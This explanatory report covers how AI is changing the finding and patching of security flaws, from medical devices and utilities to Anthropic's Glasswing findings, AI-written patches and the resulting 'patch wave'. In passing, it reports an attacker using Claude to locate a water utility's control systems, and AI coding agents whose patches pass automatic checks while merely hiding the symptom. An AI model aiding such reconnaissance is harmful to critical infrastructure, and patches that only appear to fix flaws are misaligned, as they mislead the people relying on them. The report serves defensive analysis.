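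Obscurity already gives internet-connected devices less protection than it used to. In a 2026 SANS survey on AI threats to industrial systems, 44% of respondents named internet-reachable devices as a way in, up from 33% a year earlier, and 39% had seen automated scanning and exploitation of such devices, according to Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026). Michael Hoffman, who wrote the survey report, found largely the same entry points as in 2025 but more speed and scale. These are respondents' impressions, and people who answer a survey about AI threats may be more likely than others to attribute an attack to AI. Evidence from a real intrusion is more mixed. An attacker with no history of targeting OT used Claude to find the control systems of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, but failed to get into them, according to Infosecurity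 Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*.

So far, AI has made it much easier to find industrial devices and understand what they do. Most of what it then does with them requires no unpatched flaw, so faster firmware updates would have stopped little of it. Fast patching matters more on equipment between the internet and the plant, such as remote-access gateways and the servers that manage staff devices. Dragos found a group it calls SYLVANITE breaking into US electric and water utilities through flaws in Ivanti products and passing the access to another group that specialises in operational technology. Utilities can usually patch such equipment without stopping a turbine, and the attackers rely on them being slow to do so.

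## Medical devices and hospital IT

Like utilities that buy relays containing libIEC61850, hospitals run a lot of equipment whose software only the manufacturer can change, and they have to keep treating patients while they wait for a fix.

### Devices that outlast their software

A scanner, infusion pump or laboratory analyser can stay in use for 10 to 30 years. Many of these devices run an ordinary operating system such as Windows, and Microsoft supports most versions of Windows for about ten years from release, even if a hospital buys the device years later. For example, an MRI scanner bought with Windows 7 in 2014 lost ordinary support in January 2020, when it was about six years old. If the scanner lasts 15 years, it will run for about nine of them without ordinary support, and the paid extensions that Microsoft sold covered only about three of those nine.

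In a 2023 white paper for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices, MITRE described the same mismatch, in which hospitals plan to use a device for longer than its manufacturer plans to support it. Some devices on sale in 2023 could not be reasonably protected against the attacks of the time. Poorly funded hospitals may have to choose between an insecure device and not offering the treatment at all. When a richer hospital replaces an unsupported device, it may sell the old one to a smaller hospital that is less able to manage the risk, so the device stays in use.

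### Why a hospital cannot patch its own scanner

A hospital may own a scanner but have no practical way to fix its software, because it lacks the source code and the manufacturer's test equipment and design records. Under FDA guidance from 2017, every software modification, even a small patch, is a design change that the manufacturer has to analyse, test and document. A hospital that altered the software on its own would be treating patients with a version that nobody had tested for that purpose.

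The device may also reject the change. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) recommends that devices install only updates with a valid cryptographic signature, which proves that they came from the manufacturer. This stops attackers from installing their own software, but it also means nobody else can supply a fix once the manufacturer stops.

Testing matters because a security update can have side effects. The FDA gives the example of an operating system upgrade that interferes with a device's drivers, the programs that control its hardware. On an infusion pump, this could change the dose.

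### When a patch needs FDA review

Most security patches do not need new approval. The FDA's *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016), which covers devices already in use, distinguishes controlled from uncontrolled risk. The manufacturer assesses how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw and how badly that could injure a patient, taking compensating controls into account. If the remaining risk is acceptable, it is controlled, and the fix is a routine patch that the FDA typically does not review before release. A fix for a flaw that only exposes patient data is normally routine too, because the FDA does not count the loss of confidential records as patient harm in this guidance.

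The 2017 guidance covers devices sold under a 510(k), the most common route to the US market, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The table combines the 2017 guidance with the 2016 and 2026 guidance.

| Change to a device already on sale | New FDA review? |
|---|---|
| Routine patch for a flaw with controlled risk | Typically not |
| Change made only to strengthen security, with no other effect on the device | Usually not |
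| New encryption or login method, new type of connection, or new way of delivering updates | Possibly |
| Different operating system | Depends on its effects on the rest of the device |
| Change that creates a risk of serious harm not already covered by the device's safeguards | Likely |

A manufacturer has to report an uncontrolled risk to the FDA. The agency says it will not enforce this duty if nobody is known to have died or suffered serious harm and the manufacturer meets three other conditions. It must tell customers about the flaw and suggest interim protection within 30 days of learning of it, distribute a tested fix within 60 days, and belong to an organisation that shares information about security threats. The 60-day limit is a condition for avoiding enforcement, not a general legal deadline for patching. A manufacturer meets it by distributing the fix, although the FDA expects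 manufacturers to follow up with customers afterwards.

Under these rules, FDA approval is unlikely to be the reason for most slow patches. Testing takes time whether or not the agency reviews the result, and a hospital still has to install the fix on each device, often with help from the manufacturer.

### Section 524B and the devices it leaves out

Congress gave the FDA stronger powers over new devices in December 2022 by adding section 524B to the main US law on food, drugs and medical devices. The section applies to "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA considers a device able to connect to the internet if it has a USB port.

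A manufacturer that applies to sell such a device must submit a plan for finding and handling flaws after sale. It must provide patches on a justified regular schedule, and sooner for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risk. It must also supply a software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the components in the device's software.

The requirements in section 524B apply to applications submitted from 29 March 2023. According to the FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, they apply to an older device only if its manufacturer makes a change that needs premarket review. Routine patches usually do not need this review, so a manufacturer can keep patching an old device, or stop, without becoming subject to section 524B. For example, a pump model cleared in 2022 could still be on sale in 2027 and in use in 2042 without its manufacturer having to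 meet these requirements.

Even for new devices, the law requires manufacturers to make patches available but does not require hospitals to install them, or manufacturers to support a device for as long as a hospital uses it. For devices that stay in service after support ends, the FDA recommends that manufacturers warn users that the security risk will probably grow and have a process for transferring that risk to them, which leaves hospitals responsible for flaws they cannot fix.

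The FDA reissued its guidance on 3 February 2026 but changed little. NSF's *FDA Updates Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026) states that the new version adds no technical requirements. It replaces references to the FDA's old quality rules with references to ISO 13485, the international standard that the agency incorporated into its rules from 2 February. The FDA issued it under a procedure for minor changes and clarifications, according to DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026). Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy, describes the 2025 and 2026 updates together as a major step, but the section on 524B had been in the guidance since June 2025. A new FDA inspection manual, also in force from 2 February, may matter more in practice, since Exponent reports that it includes a section on cybersecurity.

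Some old devices need more than a software patch. The FDA's *Cybersecurity* page includes a 2021 alert about Fresenius Kabi infusion systems. The company issued new software, but about 1,200 pumps also needed hardware changes. In 2019 the FDA recommended that patients replace certain Medtronic insulin pumps with better-protected models.

### Five flaws in DCMTK

Scanners, image archives and viewing stations use the DICOM standard to exchange medical images. DCMTK is an open-source DICOM toolkit, maintained by the German institute OFFIS, and manufacturers build it into many imaging products. Agarwal, who found the libIEC61850 flaws, reviewed DCMTK with AI in spring 2026 and found five flaws within a week. According to HIPAA Journal, he used ordinary subscriptions to Claude and ChatGPT, which attackers could also have bought, and then checked the results by hand.

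Agarwal's *OFFIS DCMTK* (2026) describes the flaws as follows.

| Flaw | Severity score (out of 10) | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-50003 | 9.8 | Write files outside the intended folder when a hospital system fetches images from a malicious server |
| CVE-2026-52868 | 8.2 | Read scheduling records outside the permitted area |
| CVE-2026-44628 | 7.5 | Crash the program that supplies scheduling records |
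| CVE-2026-50254 and CVE-2026-35505 | 7.5 each | Use up a service's memory until it stops, by sending faulty connection requests repeatedly |

The highest-scoring flaw, CVE-2026-50003, may not be the most urgent, because an attacker can exploit it only if a hospital system connects to a server the attacker controls, using a particular storage mode. Anyone who can reach the affected service can exploit the other four without a password. Scanners fetch scheduling records, which list who is due for a scan and when, so that staff do not have to type in each patient's details. A crash could therefore slow a radiology department even if no images were lost.

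Agarwal reported the flaws to OFFIS on 11 May. The first fix appeared in DCMTK's public code the next day and the rest by 29 May. CISA published its advisory on 30 June, 49 days after the first fix, compared with 76 days for libIEC61850. Agarwal did not mention any attacks in the disclosure.

As of 30 June, no numbered release contained the fixes, and Agarwal reported none when he wrote about the case after the libIEC61850 release of 23 July. The official record of the most serious flaw, reproduced in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-50003* (2026), recommends using a snapshot of the latest code and installing the next release when it comes out. The snapshot changes whenever developers add code, which is awkward for device manufacturers because two companies that download it in different weeks may test different software under the same name.

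Public reports also conflicted on which versions were affected. HIPAA Journal listed versions before 3.7.0, but the official record includes 3.7.0 itself. A hospital relying on HIPAA Journal could have wrongly concluded that its newest software was safe.

### What a hospital could do on 30 June

A hospital that ran DCMTK's programs on its own computers could install the snapshot or have its staff apply the fixes. For a purchased scanner or archive, it first had to find out whether the product contained DCMTK. The FDA recommends that manufacturers make each device's SBOM available to users, but devices authorised before the 2023 law may not have one. Even when an SBOM exists, it lists only the components the manufacturer declared.

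Until a manufacturer supplied a fix, the main protection was to let only trusted machines reach DICOM services. Agarwal also recommends avoiding the risky storage mode with untrusted servers and running each connection in its own process, which limits the effect of a crash. Hospitals may not be able to change those settings in a finished product, so they would have to ask the manufacturer about them. He advises hospitals to give each affected product a named owner and a date for deciding what to do, so that they don't wait indefinitely for the manufacturer.

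Under FDA rules, most manufacturers could probably have treated the fixes as routine patches. To keep the agency's leniency, a manufacturer that learned of the flaws on 30 June and judged the risk uncontrolled would have had to distribute a tested fix by 29 August.

### How many devices are exposed

The United States has no reliable national count of the legacy medical devices in use. MITRE found in 2023 that valid data on their use was lacking and recommended a pilot project to collect it. The most detailed figures come from companies that sell security products to hospitals.

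For its 2025 report, Claroty analysed more than 2.25 million connected medical devices in 351 healthcare organisations and found devices with known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs) in 99% of the organisations. That share could be high even if such devices were rare, because the organisations averaged about 6,400 devices each. If one device in 1,000 had a KEV, and these devices were spread at random, more than 99% of organisations that size would have at least one.

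Claroty found known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs) in 28% of imaging devices. About 7% or 8% of imaging devices, depending on which Claroty figure is used, had both a flaw linked to ransomware and an insecure internet connection. A KEV on a scanner is a flaw that attackers have exploited somewhere, though not necessarily on scanners.

In March 2026, RunSafe, another security vendor, surveyed 551 people involved in buying medical devices. According to TechTarget's *Medical device security improves, but cyberattacks remain pervasive*, nearly 30% said their organisations used devices past end of support, and 44% said they used such devices with known, unpatched flaws. As worded, the second group should be part of the first, yet it is larger. If these were alternative answers to one question, nearly three quarters of respondents said their organisations used unsupported devices. Either way,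 the percentages count respondents, so they don't measure the share of devices that is exposed.

The same survey found that 56% of respondents had rejected a device over security concerns, up from 46% in 2025. Stricter purchasing improves the security of new devices, but not of those already in use.

### Evidence that attacks harm patients

The FDA knows of no patient injuries or deaths from cybersecurity incidents involving the medical device flaws in its published alerts. It also knows of no specific device in clinical use that attackers deliberately targeted through those flaws. The measured harm comes from attacks on whole hospitals, when staff lose access to records, test results and scans.

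The strongest study, *Hacked to Pieces* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026), links a database of ransomware attacks to claims from Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. An earlier version with the same title (McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay) describes data on 74 attacks between 2016 and 2021, which affected 163 hospitals.

Attacked hospitals tend to be busier and less rural than others, so comparing them with all other hospitals could mislead. In the published version, Neprash and colleagues instead compared each attacked hospital with hospitals that were attacked at least five weeks later. They found no hospital characteristics that consistently predicted when an attack would come, so the two groups should differ mainly in the timing of the attack.

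According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), hospital volume fell by 17–24% in the first week of an attack and recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in hospital when the attack began, in-hospital deaths rose by 34–38% in relative terms. If 30 of every 1,000 such patients would normally have died, an attack would mean 10 or 11 more deaths. Hospitals under attack often turn ambulances away, which changes the mix of new patients. Studying patients already admitted avoids this problem.

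The result covers only Medicare patients whose claims the programme pays directly, so it may not apply to younger people. The database draws on breach reports and news coverage and may miss attacks that caused little disruption, so the measured increase in deaths may be larger than the increase in a typical attack. An earlier version of the paper by McGlave and colleagues found that deaths increased most during severe attacks and among Black patients.

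Hospitals near one hit by a cyberattack take in many of its displaced patients. McGlave and colleagues estimated that attacks on about 4% of US hospitals had affected one in four local hospital markets, but they found no rise in deaths among patients admitted to the nearby hospitals. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a review by Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026), includes a finding that the share of cardiac arrest patients who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5% at hospitals near an attacked one. The 4.5% could be as few as one patient in 22, so the size of the fall is very uncertain. Both findings could be true, because a delay that barely affects the average patient can be fatal in a cardiac arrest.

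Straw and colleagues collected 316 reports of harm, 132 from 59 published studies and 184 from Reddit posts. Besides emergency patients, they identify a risk to patients who depend on computers for treatment and can deteriorate quickly, such as people with cancer or diabetes. Attacks had interrupted radiotherapy machines and the remote monitoring of unborn babies. The review shows the kinds of harm that occur but not how often, since it counts reports without a comparison group and the Reddit posts are personal accounts. It also cites 170 reported incidents of patient harm and one confirmed death in the 2024 attack on Synnovis, which runs blood tests for London hospitals.

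### How much of the harm comes from unpatched systems

None of these studies separates attacks that began with an unpatched flaw from those that began with a stolen password or a deceptive email. McGlave and colleagues name deceptive emails and known flaws as the usual ways attackers get in, but do not say how often each is used. The 34–38% rise in deaths therefore measures the effect of successful ransomware attacks, and does not show how much of that rise was due to slow patching.

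WannaCry is the clearest case in which an unpatched flaw caused the disruption. Ghafur and colleagues found that infected hospitals had 6% fewer total admissions and 4% fewer emergency admissions. The drop in emergency admissions was smaller than the first-week fall in the US study, although the countries, patients and measures differ.

Faster patching would not prevent every attack that now begins with an unpatched flaw, since some attackers would use stolen passwords instead. It can still limit the damage once they are inside. The FDA points out that a device that poses little danger itself can give attackers a way to reach other devices, so an old thermometer on the hospital network may be a bigger risk than its function suggests.

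### NHS England's decision to hide its code

The DCMTK fixes were visible to attackers because the code was public. In spring 2026 NHS England, which oversees the health service in England, acted on a similar worry about its own software, much of which it had published for other organisations to reuse. Its concern was that new AI models could analyse the code. Reversing its previous default, new guidance to staff made all source code repositories private from 11 May unless the Engineering Board approved an exception for an "explicit and exceptional need", according to Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (2026). NHS England said it would keep publishing code where there was a clear need, so reports that it made all its public code private are overstated.

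Terence Eden, an open-source campaigner, argues in *NHS goes to war against open source* (2026) that the change came too late, because others had already copied the code. He also argues that AI tools work just as well on compiled programs and live websites. Anthropic's Windows test and *CyberBinGym* partly support this second claim, since models in both built exploits from compiled programs. But much of a website's code runs only on its owner's servers, where outsiders can send it requests but cannot download it, so hiding new server code does deprive attackers of something useful.

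How useful it is to make public code private depends on what the code contains. Linuxiac's *NHS England May Make Public GitHub Repositories Private Over AI Concerns* found that the public collection for the NHS.UK website holds mostly page designs, manuals and training material rather than sensitive healthcare systems. Hiding this material would do little to improve security.

Public code also lets outsiders find flaws and report them, as Agarwal did with DCMTK. On 14 May the UK's Government Digital Service recommended that public bodies keep code open by default and close it sparingly, because closing it adds costs and reduces scrutiny (Willison, 2026, *GDS weighs in on the NHS's decision to retreat from Open Source*). Saif Abed, a cybersecurity expert, called NHS England's move away from open source "a sensible temporary step" but wanted a funded plan to go with it (Open Source For You,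 *Open Source Policy Reversal At NHS England Amid AI Driven Security Push*).

A short closure makes sense if staff use it to look for flaws and accidentally published passwords. A permanent one is harder to justify, because an organisation that runs its own service can prepare a fix privately, install it and then publish the change. OFFIS could not protect hospitals that way, since manufacturers needed the DCMTK fix before they could update their products. NHS England's policy does not affect those products, because their manufacturers decide what to publish and open-source components such as DCMTK remain public.

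## How AI finds, writes and installs fixes

For both DCMTK and libIEC61850, the first fix appeared within a day of Agarwal's report, but weeks later owners still had no numbered release to install. Before a fix protects a machine, someone has to find the flaw, confirm it is real, write the fix, test it, release it and install it. AI has greatly reduced the effort of finding flaws and writing fixes, but a backlog is growing at the other steps, which still depend mostly on people.

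### Finding flaws

The most controlled test of AI on this work was the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, which ended in August 2025. The organisers planted 63 flaws in copies of real open-source programs. Seven finalist teams each built a system to find and repair the flaws without human help during a final of about 143 hours.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems in the final together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. They took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch, and a task cost about $152. DARPA says the teams patched 68% of the flaws they identified, but 43 is 68% of all 63 planted flaws and 80% of the 54 found. In the semifinal a year earlier, teams found 37% of the planted flaws.

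For *SoK* (2026), an academic analysis of the competition, researchers ran an ordinary fuzzer, an older type of tool that feeds software altered inputs until something breaks. It found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. The AI systems found 22 that the fuzzer missed, and for 15 of those the organisers had told them which recent code change to examine.

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18, with patches for 11, when it announced the winner. The later analysis counted 25 in ten open-source projects, with patches for 12.

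AI began finding flaws on a larger scale in April 2026, when Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives Mythos Preview to organisations that build or maintain important software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software within a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

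Outsiders cannot check most of these counts, because Anthropic and its partners keep the details private until users have had time to update. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier objected that Anthropic was asking people to take its data on trust. For its work on open-source software, however, Anthropic publishes a ledger with a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding. Once it reveals a flaw, anyone can check that the details match the earlier record.

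### Confirming that a flaw is real

Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself, and those findings are separate from the partners' 10,000. A finding is a candidate until someone reproduces it. Six outside security firms reproduce findings for Anthropic before it reports them to the projects' maintainers, who are often volunteers. Anthropic (2026) posts the counts on a public dashboard. Openwall (2026), a site for open-source security, quoted the dashboard's May figures for reports and patches.

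| Anthropic's open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reports patched | 6% | 12% |

Over those 164 days Anthropic reported about 3,500 more flaws, while maintainers patched 532. At that pace maintainers would need nearly four years to work through the 4,458 reports still open in November, even if Anthropic sent no more. The real backlog is smaller, because some reports are wrong, maintainers decide not to fix some flaws, and Anthropic misses some fixes that maintainers release quietly. But some maintainers had already asked Anthropic in May to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

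By November, the outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates and judged 94.2% of those reviewed to be real flaws. That rate overstates how many reports lead to a fix, because it includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to repair.

Anthropic also sends unreviewed findings to maintainers who ask for them, so the maintainers check the findings themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. He had analysed 34 by early November, of which 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were confirmed as low severity, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

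Pesoli and colleagues give a formula for what such checking costs. They treat it as part of the price of finding a flaw:

cost per confirmed flaw = (cost of generating reports + cost of checking them) / (number of reports × share that are real)

AI takes almost all the work out of generating reports, so most of the remaining work is checking them. Suppose each check takes two hours. If 94.2% of reports are real, maintainers spend 2.1 hours per confirmed flaw. If 15 of Stenberg's 34 reports are real, they spend 4.5 hours, and if only the six he confirmed are real, they spend more than 11. Other maintainers may find that a larger share of their reports are real, since curl is only one project and experts have searched its code for years. But volunteers were already complaining of floods of vague and mistaken AI-written reports in March, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing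 open-source software* (2026).

Garrity, the VulnCheck researcher, is one of Glasswing's harshest critics. He found 7,349 entries in Anthropic's ledger in November, of which 1,654 were duplicates and 419 had been withdrawn. He could identify only 217 fixed flaws, compared with 629 on the dashboard. The ledger identifies a finding's project only after the disclosure window closes, which probably explains much of the difference. Anthropic confirms in *About this dashboard* (2026) that many of its reports duplicated others, and that it lowered three of its totals.

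Maintainers appear to fix a larger share of flaws when they receive fewer reports and more help. FuzzingBrain, a finalist's system from the AI Cyber Challenge, later found 62 flaws in 26 projects, according to OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security. Maintainers confirmed 43 and have patched 36. The security company Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, assigned dozens of engineers to sort the AI's findings with maintainers. In the first week they submitted 64 proposed code changes to 19 projects, according to the company's *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026). These are the organisers' own counts, and 36 fixes are far fewer than Anthropic's 629.

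### Writing a correct fix

Google DeepMind announced CodeMender, an AI agent that writes security fixes, in October 2025. It had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects over six months, and Google's researchers reviewed each one before submitting it. That count includes only successful fixes, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

Team Atlanta, which won the AI Cyber Challenge, measured patching failures in *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026). The team gave ten combinations of models and coding tools the 63 planted flaws from the challenge's final, each with an input that crashed the program. Each agent had three attempts per flaw. An automatic checker tested whether the patch compiled, passed the project's existing tests and stopped the crash. The researchers then read all 630 resulting patches by hand.

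The best combination correctly fixed about 45 of the 63 flaws, up from 33 for a 2025 model under the same conditions. About 20% of its patches that passed the automatic checks were still wrong, compared with about 40% for the weakest combination, which correctly fixed about 36 flaws. These rounded figures imply that about 56 patches from the best combination passed the checks, and about 60 from the weakest. A software maker that relied on automatic checks alone could therefore have chosen the weakest combination.

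Most of the wrong patches either changed how the program normally behaves or hid the symptom. An agent might hide a memory overrun, for example, by enlarging the block of memory without correcting the miscalculation that caused the overrun. Having a model choose among patches from three different agents improved the results, but it couldn't help when none of the agents had written a correct patch.

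1Password, which makes password managers, tested harder cases in *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026). The paper covers six newly disclosed flaws in software such as Linux, Chrome and the mail server Exim. Each flaw needed changes in several places. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made 6,480 attempts to fix them, and the researchers excluded 400 in which a model seemed to have looked up the official fix.

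| Result of the remaining 6,080 attempts | Share |
|---|---|
| Closed the flaw and changed nothing else | 26.0% |
| Closed the flaw but changed how the software behaves | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw open, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

The share of clean fixes rose to 31% when the model received accurate guidance and fell to 15% when the guidance was wrong. Each attempt cost $2 to $3, so a clean fix cost roughly $8 to $11 on average, but someone has to pick it out from the three failures produced alongside it. More than a third of the patches that closed the flaw only blocked the known route to it. An attacker who reads such a patch learns where the weakness is and may find another way in.

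The 1Password result is probably too pessimistic for typical flaws, because the researchers chose only six, all complex, and limited the models' budgets and settings. Anthropic, whose model they tested, responded that a patch should be judged by running attacks against it, with experts making the final decision. Newer models have also surpassed those used in both tests. But the programs involved come with automated tests and can run on any computer, an advantage AI would lack in many legacy systems. A company with a 15-year-old controller may have neither a good set of tests nor a simulator of the plant, so its engineers would have to check more by hand.

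### Testing and releasing

Ubuntu's *New Edge archive offers opt-in AI-driven security remediation and backports* describes Surge, an AI system that Canonical, which makes Ubuntu Linux, introduced in November 2026. One agent matches flaw reports to Ubuntu's packages, and another fetches the original fix. Several competing models then backport the fix, adapting it to the older version of the program that Ubuntu ships. Other models evaluate the results and send doubtful cases to an engineer. The chosen patch goes through the same automated tests as any other Ubuntu package. Device makers also have to backport a libIEC61850 fix to put it into old firmware.

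Canonical has "a high level of confidence" in Surge, but its engineers still validate every fix before it enters the normal Ubuntu updates. Customers can turn on a separate channel to get the AI-written patches sooner. Help Net Security's *Ubuntu AI security patches are here* (2026) points out that these customers have to decide for themselves whether a patch is safe to run.

Surge does not handle the kernel, where a mistake can stop the whole computer. Canonical now starts a two-week kernel release cycle every week. It spends the first week building the kernel and running basic tests, and the second testing it on thousands of certified machines. "Expedited releases aren't possible while thoroughly testing every release candidate," the company wrote, as quoted in Help Net Security's *Ubuntu kernel CVE fixes are moving to a weekly release schedule* (2026). AI can write more tests and read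 their results, and more machines can run them in parallel, but neither shortens the wait for a fault that appears only after six days of running.

Makers and owners still have good reasons to test fixes. Microsoft's April 2026 security update often failed to install on Windows Server 2025 and could make the servers that manage logins restart repeatedly, according to Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026). Microsoft issued corrections on 19 April, five days after the update, so owners who waited a week would have avoided these problems.

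Companies that repair their own code can skip several of these steps, such as persuading a volunteer, coordinating an announcement and waiting for other companies to adopt the fix. Anthropic reports that customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in the three weeks after it released a tool called Claude Security. Over a longer period, open-source maintainers had patched 97 of the flaws Anthropic reported. The 2,100 figure is the vendor's own count and does not show how many patches were correct, but the comparison suggests that AI shortens the gap most where one organisation writes, tests and runs the software, which is rarely the case for relays or scanners.

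### Installing the fix

Nobody appears to have published a measured trial in which AI agents tested and installed updates across an organisation's machines. The evidence on this step is mostly vendors' plans. Anthropic, for example, intends to shift its support for Glasswing from finding flaws towards "disclosing, fixing, and deploying patched software". On its dashboard, Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainer has released a fix, and notes that this doesn't mean the fix is widely installed.

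AI could plausibly do much of the work of reading vulnerability reports and matching them to affected machines. Surge already discards reports that do not affect any Ubuntu package. Canonical has a complete list of its own packages, but a hospital often does not know which components its scanners contain. If a machine is missing from the inventory, as at Equifax, an agent would have to find it before matching flaws to it. The agent could test an update on a copy of an ordinary server, but a plant with one old controller has no copy to test on. Updates would still need approvals, maintenance windows and restarts.

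Automating installation also creates an attractive target. In November 2026 attackers were exploiting a critical flaw in Puppet Enterprise, which IT teams use to manage many machines from one place, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). An attacker who took over an AI agent with permission to change every machine would have the same reach. The agent could also spread a faulty update as fast as CrowdStrike did, so its owner would still need to roll out changes in stages and be able to undo them.

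### The patch wave

In May 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned of a "patch wave", a surge of security updates as AI uncovers old flaws. Microsoft fixed an average of around 100 flaws a month in 2025, but nearly 1,000 in September 2026, more than 1,400 in October and nearly 1,100 in November. By then its 2026 total had passed 5,100, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), which draws on counts by the security journalist Brian Krebs.

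Microsoft combines the fixes for each version of Windows in one monthly update, so owners do not have to install 1,400 separate patches. But a larger update is more likely to break something, and owners cannot install only some of its fixes. Suppose each fix has a one in 10,000 chance of breaking an application that an organisation needs. An update with 100 fixes would then cause a problem about 1% of the time, and one with 1,400 about 13%. No single update contains all 1,400, because Microsoft's totals cover many products, but the added risk may lead a cautious owner to test for longer just as attackers are getting faster.

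Some makers now release fixes more often, including Oracle, which has moved from quarterly to monthly security updates. If flaws turn up evenly through the year, a finished fix waits about 15 days on average for the next release, instead of about 45. This helps owners who install every month, but an owner who can stop the system only once a quarter may be worse off. That owner could install each quarterly update as soon as it came out. With monthly updates, the fixes from the first release go uninstalled for 60 days and those from the second for 30, and anyone can study them in the meantime.

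Each new fix also gives attackers a hint about the flaw it closes. Google's threat researchers and Mandiant reported in November that at least one attack operation no longer needs a person to turn a newly released patch into a working attack, according to Help Net Security. Releasing many fixes at once doesn't hide the valuable ones very well. More than 500 of Microsoft's November fixes closed flaws that let an attacker gain higher privileges, the type that Xiao and colleagues tested. At their cost of about $2,000 per exploit and their success rate of eight in 21, an attacker with an unrestricted Mythos Preview could try all 500 for less than $400,000 and get about 190 exploits. The estimate is rough because all the flaws in that test were in the kernel, and many of the 500 may not be. A government could pay that much, though many criminals could not.

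Owners can still narrow down which flaws to fix first. By mid-November, CISA's KEV catalog included only about 200 of the roughly 95,000 CVE entries assigned in 2026. According to Hackaday, the security company Fortra counted just 26 Microsoft flaws in the catalog by October, when Microsoft had already fixed more than 4,000. Starting with those is sensible, but the catalog lists flaws that attackers have already exploited, so it gives less warning as the time to build an exploit shrinks.

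Information about the remaining flaws is also becoming less detailed. NIST analysed more than 42,000 CVE entries for its National Vulnerability Database in 2025, but has announced that it can't keep up. It will prioritise flaws that attackers are known to use, and flaws in critical software or software that the federal government uses. A flaw in an obscure component of an old device may have to wait for analysis, and the device's owner may have no expert to assess it.

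### Whether the old flaws will run out

Optimists reply that the wave will pass because old flaws will run out. This happens in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, which assumes that the system gains no new flaws.

One way to test the idea is to see how often independent searchers find the same flaw. If an attacker finds *A* flaws, a defender finds *D* and *m* of them are the same, an estimate of the total is:

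*N* ≈ *A* × *D* / *m*

If two independent searches of a program each find 100 flaws and 50 of those are the same, the program probably contains about 200. If only five are the same, it probably contains about 2,000, and each search has found about 5% of them.

There are signs that different searchers find the same flaws. The developers of OpenSSH, the program that administrators use to log in to most Linux servers, have seen "a number of cases" in which a researcher independently found a flaw that AI tools had already identified. They now release fixes more often instead of saving them up. VulnCheck found that maintainers had patched 18 of the flaws in Anthropic's ledger before Anthropic reported them. Neither source gives the total searched, so the formula cannot be applied. Searchers who use similar AI models may also keep finding the same flaws and missing the same ones, which would make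 the estimate of *N* too low.

Mythos Preview found more than ten times as many flaws in Firefox as Opus 4.6 had found earlier, so a search that seems complete with one model may be far from complete with the next. Firefox 160, released in November, still fixed almost 100 CVEs. Mozilla can group several flaws under one CVE number, so that figure cannot be compared with the 271 flaws found in the spring, but a program nearly free of flaws would not need so many fixes. It's FOSS's *Canonical is Now Shipping AI-Written Security Patches to Ubuntu Pro Users* (2026) reports that Canonical expects CVE entries to grow by "another order of magnitude" in 2027. Canonical already released about 3,100 fixes a quarter in mid-2026, up from about 1,400 in early 2025. It was presenting a product for handling this growth, which gives it a reason to predict a large increase.

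Fixes can also add flaws. If each fix introduces a new flaw with probability *p*, repairing *N* flaws takes about *N*/(1 − *p*) fixes. If *p* is one in five, makers need 25% more fixes, so faulty patches alone would slow the decline in flaws but not prevent it. New features are a larger threat, because programmers keep adding code, increasingly with AI's help. The number of flaws falls only if makers find them faster than new code adds them, which is most likely at large companies that scan their code before release.

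Flaws will probably become scarcer in well-maintained software, but nobody has shown that this is happening yet. Legacy systems would gain the least. When makers fix a flaw only in newer versions, it becomes an N-day in the old one and stays open until someone rewrites the old software or replaces the machine.

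## Shielding or replacing systems that cannot be patched

An owner whose machine will never get a fix can replace it or protect it from outside with a compensating control. In the exposure model, replacement removes the machine from the count of unpatched machines, while a compensating control lowers *h*, the daily chance that an attacker compromises it. For a machine that stays unpatched, the main danger from AI is a higher attack rate, and cutting *h* to a tenth would cancel out a tenfold rise.

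| Control | What the attacker loses | How the control usually fails |
|---|---|---|
| Removal from the internet | The direct route to the device | Someone has installed a connection the owner doesn't know about |
| Isolation inside the network | The route from other machines | The attacker steals a password for a permitted route |
| Virtual patching | The known attack message | The attacker sends a variant that the rule does not match |
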